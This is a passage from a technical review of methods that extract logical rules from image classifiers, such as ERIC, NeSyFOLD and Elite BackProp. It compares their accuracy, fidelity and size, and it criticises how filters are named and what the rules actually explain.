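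The threshold also depends on the other pictures in the training set. A fifth picture with a norm of 20 would raise the mean to 8, the standard deviation to 6.32 and the threshold to 9.23. The pictures with norms 6 and 8 would then count as "false", even though they have not changed. Odense and d'Avila Garcez chose their thresholds to be informative about the network's label, but the formulas in ERIC and NeSyFOLD do not use labels, so a threshold can fall in the middle of a group of pictures that the network treats alike.

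### Learning rules from the table

Binarisation produces a table of true and false values, with one row per training picture and one column per filter. Rule learners handle such tables well, but here the columns have numbers instead of names.

ERIC grows a decision tree on this table. NeSyFOLD uses FOLD-SE-M, an algorithm that learns default rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins". FOLD-SE-M searches for conditions that cover many pictures of one class and few of any other. It then learns exceptions for the pictures from other classes that those conditions also cover and, if necessary, exceptions to those exceptions. The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies decides the label.

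In a 2023 workshop paper, also called *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta print a rule set that distinguishes bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens. With the filters already named, its first rule labels a picture "kitchen" if cabinet1 is active, unless

- cabinet4 and cabinet8 are both inactive, or
- bed1 is active and cabinet2 is inactive, or
- the filter named "countertop, toilet, sink" is active and cabinet5 and cabinet6 are both inactive.

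In the paper's notation, this rule and its exceptions contain 11 predicates. Writing the same rule without exceptions would take $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$ rules with four predicates each, or 48 predicates in all. ERIC's rules have no exceptions, so comparing the number of predicates favours NeSyFOLD. That may be fair, because one rule with three exceptions is probably easier to follow than twelve rules, but the two counts measure different things.

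### Accuracy, fidelity and size

The table below gives the results Padalkar and colleagues report. The photographs of rooms and roads come from Places, a large collection of scenes. "Size" is the total number of predicates in the rules. The figures for ERIC come from its developers' papers because its code is proprietary.

| Classes | Number | Network accuracy | ERIC accuracy | ERIC fidelity | ERIC size | NeSyFOLD accuracy | NeSyFOLD fidelity | NeSyFOLD size |
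|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 52 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 28 |
| The same and kitchen | 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 118 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 49 |
| The same, dining room and living room | 5 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 171 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 131 |
| The same and five kinds of office, waiting room and hotel room | 10 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 208 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 131 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 3 | 0.96 | 0.90 | not given | 127 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 26 |
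| Desert road, driveway, highway | 3 | 0.89 | 0.75 | not given | 176 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 60 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 626 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 418 |

NeSyFOLD does better than ERIC in every row, but the two methods explain different networks. Padalkar and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, while Townsend and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. The network accuracy column applies only to NeSyFOLD. For the two sets of roads, Townsend and colleagues report network accuracies of 94.7% and 83.6%, so their rules lose 4.4 and 8.6 percentage points relative to the network. NeSyFOLD's rules lose about 4 and 10 points. In these two cases, NeSyFOLD's higher accuracy seems to come mostly from the better network.

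Other results do favour NeSyFOLD's rules. In a longer preprint of *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2023) report an accuracy of 0.85 for driveways, forest roads and streets, against 0.70 for ERIC. ERIC's rules were 21 points less accurate than their network, while NeSyFOLD's could have been at most 15 points less accurate than theirs, because a network's accuracy can't exceed 1.00. On handwritten digits, which the 2024 paper leaves out, the workshop paper reports slightly higher fidelity for ERIC (0.93 against 0.91), with a larger rule set (413 predicates against 271).

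Padalkar and colleagues measure interpretability by the size of the rule set, citing experiments in which people found larger rule sets harder to interpret. They also argue that size matters less to someone checking a single prediction, since a logic interpreter can print the one rule that applied and the conditions that satisfied it. This argument holds for an auditor with one disputed picture, but not for someone who wants to know what the classifier does in general.

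### What happens as classes are added

The first four rows of the table start with two rooms and add more classes. The accuracy lost by replacing the dense layers with NeSyFOLD's rules grows from 5 points with two classes to 10 with three, 21 with five and 28 with ten. With ten classes, the rules disagree with the network on more than half of the pictures. The network's accuracy also falls, from 0.97 with two classes to 0.70 with ten.

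Even to get the figures for ten classes, Padalkar and colleagues had to learn the rules from only the 10% of pictures in each class on which the network was most confident. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2023) reports that NeSyFOLD's fidelity on the same ten classes averaged only 0.23 because two of the five runs produced no rules. That average fits a fidelity of zero for the two failed runs and about 0.38 for the other three.

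Padalkar and colleagues attribute the drop in fidelity with more classes to binarisation. They argue that each new class needs more filters, and each filter loses information when it becomes true or false. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because fidelity is 0.75 with 43 kinds of traffic sign, higher than with five kinds of room. Signs have crisp edges and standard designs, while a dining room and a living room can contain much the same furniture. ERIC's results also suggest that the choice of classes matters. Townsend and colleagues tested all ten combinations of three kinds of road from a set of five, and the loss of test accuracy ranged from 0.1 points (desert roads, forest roads and highways) to 21.3 (driveways, forest roads and streets).

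It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from binarisation. Taking the norm discards where a filter responds, the threshold discards how strongly it responds, and the rule learner then ignores most of the filters. Fidelity measures the combined effect. In ERIC, both fidelity and accuracy improved as the decision tree grew deeper, so some of the loss in the shallower trees came from the limit on rule length. One could separate these effects by training a flexible classifier on the same table of trues and falses. Its disagreement with the network would roughly estimate the loss from the norm and threshold, and the rest would come from the rule learner. None of these papers reports such a test. Padalkar and colleagues do find that a network trained to use fewer filters per class usually loses less, which supports their explanation.

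### How the filters get their names

Townsend and colleagues named each filter by hand, using the ten training pictures with the highest norm for that filter. The rules reduced the number of filters to inspect, from 512 to 33 in the best case. Three of the filters responded most strongly to streets, but the pictures for one featured walls, those for another featured cars, and those for the third featured crowds. The network had apparently divided the class into kinds of street that its training labels did not distinguish.

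Some filters were hard to name. The pictures for one filter seemed to share only the presence of something in the middle, such as a car, a lake or some planks of wood. Townsend and colleagues called the filter "TreesMisc" and suggested that it might respond to a regularity that people have no word for yet.

With the filters' names filled in, one of ERIC's rules labels a picture "street" if there is a crowd and no grass. This works reasonably well when the only alternatives are desert roads and forest roads, though it would not do as a definition of a street. One picture of a forest road showed people and no grass, which may explain why both the network and the rules labelled it a street.

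NeSyFOLD automates the naming with ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the object that each pixel belongs to. For each filter that appears in the rules, the program

1. finds the ten annotated pictures with the highest norm,
2. enlarges the filter's map to the size of the picture and keeps the highlighted pixels,
3. calculates what share of those pixels belongs to each kind of object, and
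4. combines the shares from the ten pictures and names the filter after the object with the highest score, along with any others within a chosen margin of it.

With a margin of 0.1, a filter that scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers is named "cabinets1 door1". The numbers in the name distinguish filters that share a word.

Padalkar and colleagues call the share in the third step "intersection over union", which is a standard measure of overlap. Their formula, however, divides by the highlighted area alone, and this favours large objects. Suppose a filter highlights 1,000 pixels around a mirror, of which 400 belong to the mirror and 600 to the wall behind it. The mirror covers 500 pixels in the whole picture and the wall 20,000. By the formula in the paper, the wall scores 0.60 and the mirror 0.40, so the filter becomes "wall". Real intersection over union would give

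$$\text{mirror: } \frac{400}{1{,}000 + 500 - 400} \approx 0.36 \qquad \text{wall: } \frac{600}{1{,}000 + 20{,}000 - 600} \approx 0.03$$

and the filter would become "mirror". This may be one reason why walls are so common in the names.

The annotations also limit which names the program can give to filters. In one of Padalkar and Gupta's rule sets, two predicates called "wall" help to identify bathrooms. Padalkar and Gupta think the filters probably respond to tiles, but ADE20K labels those pixels only as "wall". The images of traffic signs and handwritten digits have no such annotations, so the program cannot name any of the filters in the rules for those images.

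### One filter with several meanings, one name for several filters

The margin determines how much of a mixed response the name reflects. In the example with cabinets and doors, a margin of 0.05 would give the name "cabinets1", although doors account for 40% of the score. A wider margin adds doors to the name, but the reader then can't tell whether the filter responds to either object alone or only to both together. Padalkar and Gupta find it hard to tell whether their predicate "cabinet4_wall5" responds to cabinets and walls separately or to places where a cabinet meets a wall.

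The opposite problem is that many filters share a word. In the preprint's rule set for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, twelve filters have "bed" in their names and fifteen have "wall". The kitchen rule above uses six filters called "cabinet". Each of its three exceptions requires cabinet1 to be active and at least one other cabinet filter to be inactive. If the word meant the same thing each time, no exception could apply, and the rule would shrink to "a kitchen is a room with a cabinet". The exceptions can apply only because the six filters respond to different things, and the names don't show how they differ.

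Paraphrasing such a rule in English can change it further. Padalkar and colleagues summarise the kitchen rule as requiring cabinets, no bed and no combination of countertop, toilet and sink. But the rule accepts a picture in which bed1 is active if cabinet2 is also active.

Negated conditions are especially easy to misread. "Not bed1" is true whenever that filter's norm falls below its threshold, which can happen in a room with a bed if one of the other eleven "bed" filters responds instead. A reader will naturally take the condition to mean that there is no bed.

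### Tests of the names

Padalkar and colleagues checked whether filters fit their names. For test pictures that the rules classified correctly, they found the rule that applied and looked at the regions that its active filters highlighted. A filter's name passed if at least one object in it was adequately visible in those regions. The average pass rate rose as the margin grew.

This would be expected even from a poor naming method, because a longer name has more chances to pass. The test also leaves out pictures that the rules got wrong and all conditions of the form "not bed". Seeing a wall in the highlighted region does not show that the filter responds to walls. The two-way test for semantic match that Cinà and colleagues propose would be a stricter check. Each filter's name is based on only ten pictures, but the three-class sets have 12,000 training pictures, so a filter that is active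 on a quarter of them makes its predicate true 3,000 times.

In the workshop paper, Padalkar and colleagues trained a network on deserts, highways and lakes, found the filters named "sand" and "water", and wrote a rule by hand that a picture shows a beach if both filters are active. The network had no class for beaches, yet the rule applied to 690 out of 1,000 pictures of them. This is decent evidence that the two names aren't just accidents of the training classes. But the test used only pictures of beaches, so a rule that labelled every picture a beach would have scored 100%. Judging the rule also requires knowing how often it applies to other pictures, such as a lake with a sandy shore or a desert under a blue sky.

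### Grouping similar filters

To allow for concepts that are spread over several filters, Padalkar and Gupta group similar filters before binarisation, in a version called NeSyFOLD-G. For each filter, they take the ten pictures with the highest norm and compare its maps with those of every other filter by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(A, B) = \frac{\sum_j A_j B_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j A_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j B_j^2}}$$

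where $j$ runs over the positions in the grid. Two maps that light up in the same places score 1 even if one is twice as strong, and two maps that light up in entirely different places score 0. A filter's group contains every filter whose average score is above a cutoff, which was 0.8 for the rule sets in the paper. The norm of the group is the average of its members' norms, and the threshold formula then works as before. There are still as many groups as filters, and one filter can belong to many groups.

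Grouping makes the rules shorter. For bathrooms and bedrooms, the size falls from 28 predicates to 11, and for five rooms from 131 to 83. The smallest reduction is for desert roads, driveways and highways, from 60 to 53. Fidelity changes by at most 0.02 in every set except the one with ten classes, where it rises from 0.23 to 0.33. That rise is mainly because only one run failed to produce rules with grouping, compared with two without. If the reported averages count failed runs as zero, the successful runs averaged about 0.41 with grouping and 0.38 without.

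Grouping shortens the rules but doesn't recover much of what the network has learned. The predicates' names also remain uncertain. The program names each group by averaging its members' scores, using the same annotations, and the "wall" predicates that probably stand for tiles come from this grouped version. Each predicate now also depends on several filters, so part of the complexity has moved from the rules into the definitions of the predicates.

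### Wrong names and lost information

A wrong name doesn't change a rule's fidelity, as with the patch of blue that might be called sky. Townsend and colleagues defend their method by pointing out that the rules approximate the network whatever the filters are called. They are right, so a fidelity of 0.93 for bathrooms and bedrooms is no evidence that the filter called "bed" responds to beds.

Binarising the filters' responses can lower the rules' fidelity but does not affect the filters' names. Even if a filter responded only to beds and had a perfect name, the rules could have low fidelity because the network distinguishes a strong response from a weak one. Better thresholds could raise fidelity, but better annotations would improve only the names.

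### A summary of behaviour and an account of computation

In their 2026 survey, Sawant and Krejčí caution that rules of this kind often approximate a model's decision boundary, the line between inputs that get different labels, without describing the computation that produces it. They say these rules complement research on the internal workings of networks but serve a different purpose.

A rule can agree with the network on every image in a collection and still depend on a different object. Suppose every bathroom in the collection has both a mirror and a washbasin, and no bedroom has either. The dense layers give weight only to the washbasin, but the rule learner happens to pick the mirror. The rule "if there is a mirror, bathroom" has a fidelity of 100% on this collection, but editing the mirror out of a bathroom picture would change the rule's answer without changing the network's.

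Townsend and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that their rules faithfully represent how the network "thinks", even where a person would reason differently. Their claim has some basis, because the conditions in their rules refer to real filters in the network, and the dense layers do receive the output of those filters. But the way the rules combine the filters comes from a decision tree fitted to the network's outputs, not from the weights of the dense layers. One could test whether the network depends on a filter in the way a rule suggests by switching that filter off inside the network and checking whether the label changes. None of these papers reports such a test.

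Padalkar and colleagues propose another way to avoid the problem, which is to replace the dense layers with the rules. The rules are then the last step of the hybrid model's computation, so their faithfulness is not in doubt. However, the hybrid model is less accurate, scoring 84% instead of 94% for three kinds of room (see the table).

In the hybrid, the rules cover only the last step. Thirteen convolutional layers turn pixels into filter responses, and no rule explains why the filter called "bed" is active for a particular picture. The rules can be so short largely because these layers also handle the variation in how beds look. Townsend and colleagues tried to extend the rules downwards by chaining rules for successive layers, from the thirteenth to the eighth. Accuracy fell with each added layer, and the number of predicates grew exponentially. The layers below the eighth remained unexplained.

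## Training image models so that rules fit them

ERIC and NeSyFOLD apply a threshold to each filter in a trained network, which turns the filter's activation into true or false. Ordinary training doesn't prepare the filters for this, because the dense layers can use the exact strength of each filter's response. Some researchers have therefore changed the training so that little is lost in the conversion.

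### Elite BackProp

The three developers of ERIC made an early attempt in 2021. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, in *Elite BackProp*, train a network to handle each class with a small set of filters. During training, the algorithm keeps a running total of how strongly each filter responds to each class. The $K$ filters with the highest totals form the elite of that class, and any other filter that responds to a picture of the class adds to the loss:

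$$R = \sum_i \sum_{j \notin E(c_i)} \frac{D_{c_i,j}}{D_{c_i,(K)}}\, A_{ij}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the response of filter $j$ to picture $i$, $c_i$ is the picture's class, and $E(c_i)$ is the set of elite filters for that class. $D_{c,j}$ is the filter's running total for class $c$, and $D_{c,(K)}$ is the lowest total among the elite filters of class $c$.

Suppose $K$ is 2 and four filters have totals of 100, 80, 60 and 8 for streets. The filters with 100 and 80 have no penalty. The penalty for the filter with 60 is $60/80 = 0.75$ of its response to each street image, and for the filter with 8 it is a tenth of its response. The penalty is weighted most heavily on the filter just outside the top two, so responses to streets become concentrated in a few filters. One filter can belong to several elites, so a single tree filter can serve forest roads, highways and streets.

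Kasioumis and colleagues fitted decision trees to a VGG16 network before and after training it with Elite BackProp. For three kinds of road, the number of different filters in the rules fell from 44 to 12, and fidelity rose from 82% to 90%. For six kinds of animal, the number of filters fell from 54 to 26, and fidelity rose from 58% to 73%. The network became slightly more accurate in both cases. Another method, which keeps only the strongest activations in a layer, reached almost the same fidelity on the animals (71%) but needed 48 filters. Sparse activity of any kind may therefore improve fidelity, while Elite BackProp is particularly good at producing short rules.

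Elite BackProp may also make filters easier to name. In one hand-picked example, a filter responded to trees, roads and cyclists before the training and only to trees afterwards. Padalkar and colleagues also found that filters matched their names more often after the training, and the names had fewer words.

Adding Elite BackProp to NeSyFOLD cuts the average rule set from 120 predicates to 36. Sawant and Krejčí describe the reduction as often more than 60%, with no loss of accuracy or fidelity. This is roughly right, since the cut exceeds 60% for five of the seven sets of classes and accuracy never falls by more than one percentage point. However, accuracy rarely rises much either. For five kinds of room, the rules' accuracy increases from 64% to 67%, while the network's is 85%. Elite BackProp limits how many filters respond to a class, but their responses can still take any value, and the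 threshold still discards the differences between those values.

### Filters with a target of 0 or 1

Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, address this directly. They assign $K$ filters to each class, usually five. For every training picture, the filters assigned to its class have a target of 1 and all others have a target of 0. The method takes the norm $a_{ij}$ of filter $j$'s map for picture $i$, subtracts the filter's threshold $\theta_j$, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

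$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_{ij} - \theta_j)}}$$

The new part of the loss then penalises the distance between $s_{ij}$ and its target $t_{ij}$, averaged over $N$ pictures and $F$ filters:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = -\frac{1}{NF}\sum_{i,j}\Big[t_{ij}\ln s_{ij} + (1 - t_{ij})\ln(1 - s_{ij})\Big]$$

Training minimises the usual classification loss plus five times this one. For the filter from the previous section, with a threshold of 4.57, a norm of 8 gives $s = 0.97$ and a norm of 4 gives 0.36. If the picture belongs to the filter's class, the second loss is 0.03 at a norm of 8 and 1.02 at a norm of 4. If it doesn't, the values are 3.46 and 0.45. In both cases this loss is lowest when the norm is far from the threshold on the correct side, so rounding $s$ to 0 or 1 at the end changes little.

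The table shows the results in percent, except for size, which is the number of predicates. The last column is the accuracy of the same retrained network when its own dense layers predict the label.

| Classes | Rules, Elite BackProp | Size | Rules, class-specific filters | Size | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 92 | 12 | 98 | 5 | 97 |
| 3 rooms | 86 | 16 | 95 | 7 | 94 |
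| 5 rooms | 67 | 30 | 75 | 8 | 85 |
| 10 rooms | 44 | 65 | 61 | 29 | 69 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 91 | 7 | 97 | 7 | 96 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 78 | 23 | 89 | 18 | 88 |
| 43 traffic signs | 85 | 99 | 95 | 43 | 98 |
| Average | 78 | 36 | 87 | 17 | 90 |

The paper correctly reports that, on average, its rule sets are 53% smaller, their accuracy is nine points higher than with Elite BackProp, and they trail the network by three points. However, no single set of rooms or roads has a three-point gap. The rules are one point better than the network on the four sets with two or three classes, ten points worse on five rooms, and eight points worse on ten. The loss that grew with the number of rooms is much smaller than before, but it remains.

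The figures for Elite BackProp are identical to those in the earlier NeSyFOLD experiments, which used one-tenth the learning rate. Some of the nine-point gap may therefore come from other differences in training.

### What the targets teach a filter

These results come from assigning filters to classes at random, which worked slightly better on average than choosing the filters that already responded most to each class. When Padalkar and colleagues trained the network normally for 50 rounds before adding the new loss, the rules averaged 77%, no better than with Elite BackProp. The method seems to work by shaping what filters respond to from the start of training, and it is less successful at making an already specialised network readable.

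The class label defines the filter's new task. A filter assigned to bathrooms has a target of 1 for every bathroom, so one that detected only bathtubs would be penalised for each bathroom photo that doesn't show the tub. The loss therefore favours a filter that detects bathrooms in general. In the pictures that most activate the main bathroom filter, the overlays show toilets and sinks, which is as consistent with a bathroom detector as with an object detector. If the filter does detect bathrooms, the rule "if filter 145 is active, bathroom" is accurate but almost uninformative.

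Padalkar and colleagues identify binarisation after training as the root cause of the lost accuracy. The improvement from their training loss is consistent with that, but the loss has two effects. It pushes responses away from the threshold, and it ties each filter to a class, which makes the rule learner's task easier even if binarisation doesn't reduce accuracy. Pushing responses towards 0 or 1 without class targets would separate the two effects.

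### A sparse concept layer for transformers

Vision transformers have largely displaced convolutional networks, and they have no filters in their last layer to put into rules. The version used here cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. In every layer, an attention head then replaces each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all patches:

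$$\mathbf{h}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{q}$, $\mathbf{k}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ (query, key and value) are computed from the patches, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A convolutional filter applies the same fixed weights at every position, so in principle its map has a stable meaning. But the weights $w_{ij}$ depend on the picture, so the same head may combine a pillow with a headboard in one bedroom and with a window in another, which makes it hard to say what the head detects. A standard transformer predicts the label from the 768 numbers in an extra summary vector, which also draws on all patches.

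Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, replace the final classifier with a sparse concept layer. Each of its 128 neurons computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. After training, values above 0.5 count as true, and NeSyFOLD's rule learner extracts rules from the resulting true/false values. Unlike the sparse autoencoders that inspired it, the layer doesn't have to reconstruct its input from the few active units, so it can discard anything that doesn't help to tell the classes apart.

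Three losses shape the layer. The supervised contrastive loss makes pictures of the same class produce similar patterns across the 128 neurons. For a picture $i$ in a training batch, with $P(i)$ the other pictures of its class, it is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{\mathbf{z}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{\mathbf{z}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}_a/\tau}}$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the layer's output, scaled to a standard length, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. It is low when $i$ resembles its classmates much more than it resembles the other pictures. The entropy loss pushes each neuron towards 0 or 1: a value of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a value of 0.95 costs 0.20. The sparsity loss is the average activation, so it keeps most neurons near 0. A layer that was off for every picture would satisfy the entropy and sparsity losses perfectly, and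 only the contrastive loss prevents that.

| Classes | Standard transformer, % | Retrained transformer with rules, % | Rules | Predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 99 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 rooms | 98 | 99 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 rooms | 90 | 98 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 rooms | 76 | 94 | 10 | 14 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 97 | 99 | 3 | 3 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 91 | 98 | 5 | 5 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99 | 98 | 43 | 51 |

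The average gain is 5.14 percentage points. The journal version also gives it as 5.4% and 5.5%, but the table supports 5.14 points, which is a relative gain of 5.5%. Half of the total gain comes from the ten rooms, and the median gain is two points.

### Where the gain comes from

The comparison changes both the training losses and the way labels are assigned. The standard transformer was trained on the usual classification loss and assigns labels with its usual final layer, while the other model was trained on three different losses and assigns labels with rules. Padalkar and Gupta don't report results for an ordinary classifier on top of the retrained layer's 128 outputs, which would separate the effects of the two changes.

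The retraining is by far the more likely source. The rules can use only the 128 true-or-false values, and they use about a dozen of them for the ten rooms. An unrestricted classifier with the same values could copy the rules exactly, so its best possible accuracy is at least as high. Rules can still be more accurate in practice if the other classifier overfits, meaning that it learns accidental features of the training pictures, but it would be surprising if that explained 18 points. This suggests that the rules reduce accuracy little, if at all, once the layer has trained for them. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that rules improve a transformer.

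In the experiments with class-specific filters, the dense layers and the rules use the same retrained network, and the rules outperform the dense layers by at most one point.

The 94% for ten types of room also needs independent confirmation. A person could easily confuse some of these types in a photograph, such as bedrooms with hotel rooms or offices with home offices.

For traffic signs, the rules reached 98% even though the entropy and sparsity losses had weights of only 0.001, against 4 for the contrastive loss. Separately pushing the neurons towards 0 or 1 seems to have been almost unnecessary in that case, which is some evidence that tying activations to classes accounts for much of how well the rules fit.

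### Rules made of absences

With names filled in, the journal version's rules for three rooms are:

- If there is a bed, bedroom.
- Otherwise, if there is no water cooler, tray, refrigerator or range, bathroom.
- Otherwise, if there is a refrigerator, kitchen.

The bathroom rule works by elimination and contains no information about bathrooms themselves. If a picture must show one of three rooms and has no bed, it shows a bathroom or a kitchen. If it also has no kitchen equipment, it shows a bathroom.

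A photograph of a forest has no bed and no refrigerator, so these rules label it a bathroom. In the preprint, Padalkar and Gupta give another list for the same three rooms, which tests only for the absence of objects. It begins "if there is no shower screen, bedroom", so it labels the forest a bedroom. Their list for five rooms checks for a toilet and then a fireplace, and labels whatever is left "dining room" if it has no bed or railing, so the forest becomes a dining room. The rules for three kinds of road have the same fault. They end with "if there is no building, forest road", and would probably give that label to a picture of a kitchen.

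These predictions assume that the neurons' names are accurate. Nobody knows how the neurons would respond to a forest, because the experiments used only pictures from the known classes. A standard classifier with three labels would also have to give the forest one of them, but it wouldn't offer a reason that a reader could mistake for a description of bathrooms.

A rule list that requires certain things to be present can handle an image of a forest better than a standard classifier. The preprint's rules for two rooms are "if there are bathroom tiles and a shower screen, bathroom" and "if there is a bed and a duvet, bedroom". The forest satisfies neither rule, so the list correctly gives no answer.

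The definition of a bathroom also depends on the other classes. With three classes of room, it is a room without kitchen equipment, and with five, it is a room with a toilet. These rules separate a particular set of classes, so adding a class can make any of them wrong.

### Neurons as a code for the classes

The neurons' names can't be right. The first rule in the preprint's list of absences labels a picture "bedroom" unless the neuron called "shower screen" is active. Kitchens don't have shower screens, so if the name were accurate, the rule would label nearly every kitchen a bedroom. But accuracy is 99%, with almost no variation between runs, so the neuron must be active for nearly all kitchens as well as bathrooms. It therefore detects "not a bedroom" rather than shower screens.

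The rules for ten rooms are stranger. They include these three, in the order in which the program tries them:

- If bed1 is active and bed2 is not, bedroom.
- If bed1 is active, home office.
- If bed2 is active and bathtub1 is not, waiting room.

Because the rules are checked in order, they classify a picture as a bedroom if bed1 is active without bed2, a home office if both are active, and a waiting room if bed2 is active without bed1. Other neurons also work in pairs. For example, the neuron called "shelves" indicates a living room or a conference room, depending on whether a second neuron is active. The rules work well as a code, though they are absurd when read as English. Another rule in the list is "if there is a floor, kitchen".

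This can happen because the losses reward a layer that gives each class its own pattern of a few active neurons, and they do not require any neuron to correspond to an object. Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some labels can mislead. They found one neuron that consistently responds to beds and two that respond to mixtures, and they suggest that people inspect heatmaps of the few neurons that appear in the rules. They attribute the problem to attention, which mixes information from the whole picture, and to a naming program designed for convolutional filters. Those are probably part of the cause, but better names would not make neurons that encode classes correspond to objects.

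It also weakens rule complexity as a measure of interpretability. The 43 traffic signs have 43 rules with 51 predicates in total, so most signs have a single neuron of their own. A rule set can hardly be shorter than that, yet a rule like "if the stop-sign neuron is active, the sign is a stop sign" adds nothing to the model's output. The experiments that these papers cite have found that long rule sets are hard to understand, but it doesn't follow that the shortest ones explain the most.

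### Explaining a different model

An obvious objection is that the rules explain the retrained network rather than the normally trained one that people wanted explained. When Padalkar and colleagues report a gap of three points to the "original CNN", they mean the network after training with the new loss. That network is as accurate as a normally trained one, but it may give different answers. Two networks that are each right on 90% of pictures can disagree on up to 20% of them. None of the papers on Elite BackProp, class-specific filters or the transformer measures how often the retrained model agrees with a normally trained one.

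In one training variant, Padalkar and colleagues removed the classification loss and kept only the targets for the filters. The dense layers then learned nothing, and the network's accuracy fell to that of a random guess (50% for two rooms, 10% for ten). The rules still averaged 79% accuracy, slightly better than with Elite BackProp. But their fidelity averaged 24%, so they do not explain the network's decisions. In the paper's words, this rule set "does not follow the original model at all".

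The reply, as with NeSyFOLD's hybrid model, is to replace the old model with the new one. Padalkar and Gupta take this view, and call their rules a decision layer rather than an explanation added afterwards. The reply is now more convincing for someone about to build a classifier, because the new model no longer loses accuracy with two or three classes.

Training a model so that rules fit it doesn't help someone who has to explain a model that already exists. An investigator who wants to know why a camera system misread a sign last month needs to explain the system that was running then. An outside auditor usually can't retrain the model.

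### Reading rules exactly from the weights

Another line of work removes the approximation between network and rules altogether. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses a logic devised by the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. Its "and" and "or" are

$$x \otimes y = \max(0,\, x + y - 1), \qquad x \oplus y = \min(1,\, x + y)$$

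and "not $x$" is $1 - x$. A neuron that adds its inputs and cuts off the result below 0 and above 1 can compute these exactly. With two weights of 1 and a constant of −1 it computes "and", and with a constant of 0 it computes "or". A weight of −1 negates an input. If every neuron has such weights and a matching constant, the network is a logical formula, and nobody has to search for rules that imitate it.

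This lets the activations keep their intermediate values instead of being binarised. The weights are rounded instead, so training has to drive them to −1, 0 or 1, a step that Leandro calls crystallisation and that is harder in deep networks. He shows that a shortcut connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, helps. The neuron that does the adding has two weights of 1 by design, so with a constant of −1 or 0 it is always an exact "and" or "or", though the neurons inside the layer have no such guarantee.

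Leandro tested this on six small public tables and no images. They cover edible and poisonous mushrooms, heart disease, breast cancer and three artificial puzzles about robots, with between 17 and 111 columns. He reports only one formula that he could read off without any approximation, for one of the robot puzzles:

$$\neg(\textit{body shape} \oplus \textit{jacket colour})$$

The formula classifies 97.2% of the test cases correctly, but it came from one of ten runs, which averaged 71%. On the breast cancer data, the method that produced this formula never reached whole-number weights in ten runs. Two other training methods always reach them, but their networks generally need approximate rewriting before anyone can read them as logic. Average accuracies for heart disease were between 57% and 61%, no better than always answering "healthy", which is right for 37 of the 61 test patients (about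 61%). Leandro also presents a readable heart disease formula with 85% accuracy, but his results table gives exactly 60% for all ten runs of the method that supposedly produced it.

So a network can be its own rule set, but so far the evidence comes from tables whose columns already have names. Even there, the printed formula for the robot puzzles doesn't specify which shape or colour it means, although each has its own column. For a photograph, an exact reading of the network would produce a formula about pixels. It would match the network perfectly, but its conditions would be unreadable, as they would be if Lal and Mithal's method were applied to a small black-and-white picture.

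## Rules over descriptions of an image

The extraction methods for images described so far take their conditions from inside the network and then have to name them. A rule learner can instead start with named conditions. If someone has noted that a photograph shows a dog, a sofa and a window, the learner can treat those notes as columns in a table and look for combinations that go with the network's labels. Every condition is readable from the start, and the method doesn't need access to the network's internals, so it suits an auditor who can only submit pictures and record the outputs. But because the conditions don't come from the network, a rule can match the labels perfectly and still have little to do with how the network produces them.

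### Annotation first

Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, proposed this approach for both text and images. An annotation tool turns each input into a list of meaningful objects, the black box labels the input, and a rule learner works on the lists. For text, they cited TagMe, an existing tool that links keywords to Wikipedia concepts, so that a condition can refer to the article on the carmaker Jaguar instead of the ambiguous word "jaguar". They hoped that similar tools would be developed for images and would automatically uncover biased rules, such as one that calls an animal a wolf if there is a big white zone behind it.

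They also raise the objection that annotation tools are often black boxes themselves, so their method explains one black box through others. They reply that every explanation translates something complex into simpler things that the user understands or at least trusts, and that a well-validated tool would qualify as one of those things.

That is reasonable as long as the tool and the network make different mistakes. Suppose a network labels an image "wolf" whenever it detects snow, and both the network and the annotation tool mistake white sand for snow. The rule "if there is snow, wolf" then has perfect fidelity, and a reader will wrongly conclude that the network distinguishes snow from sand. Pedreschi and colleagues tested the idea only on a table of criminal defendants, not on images.

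### Semantic queries

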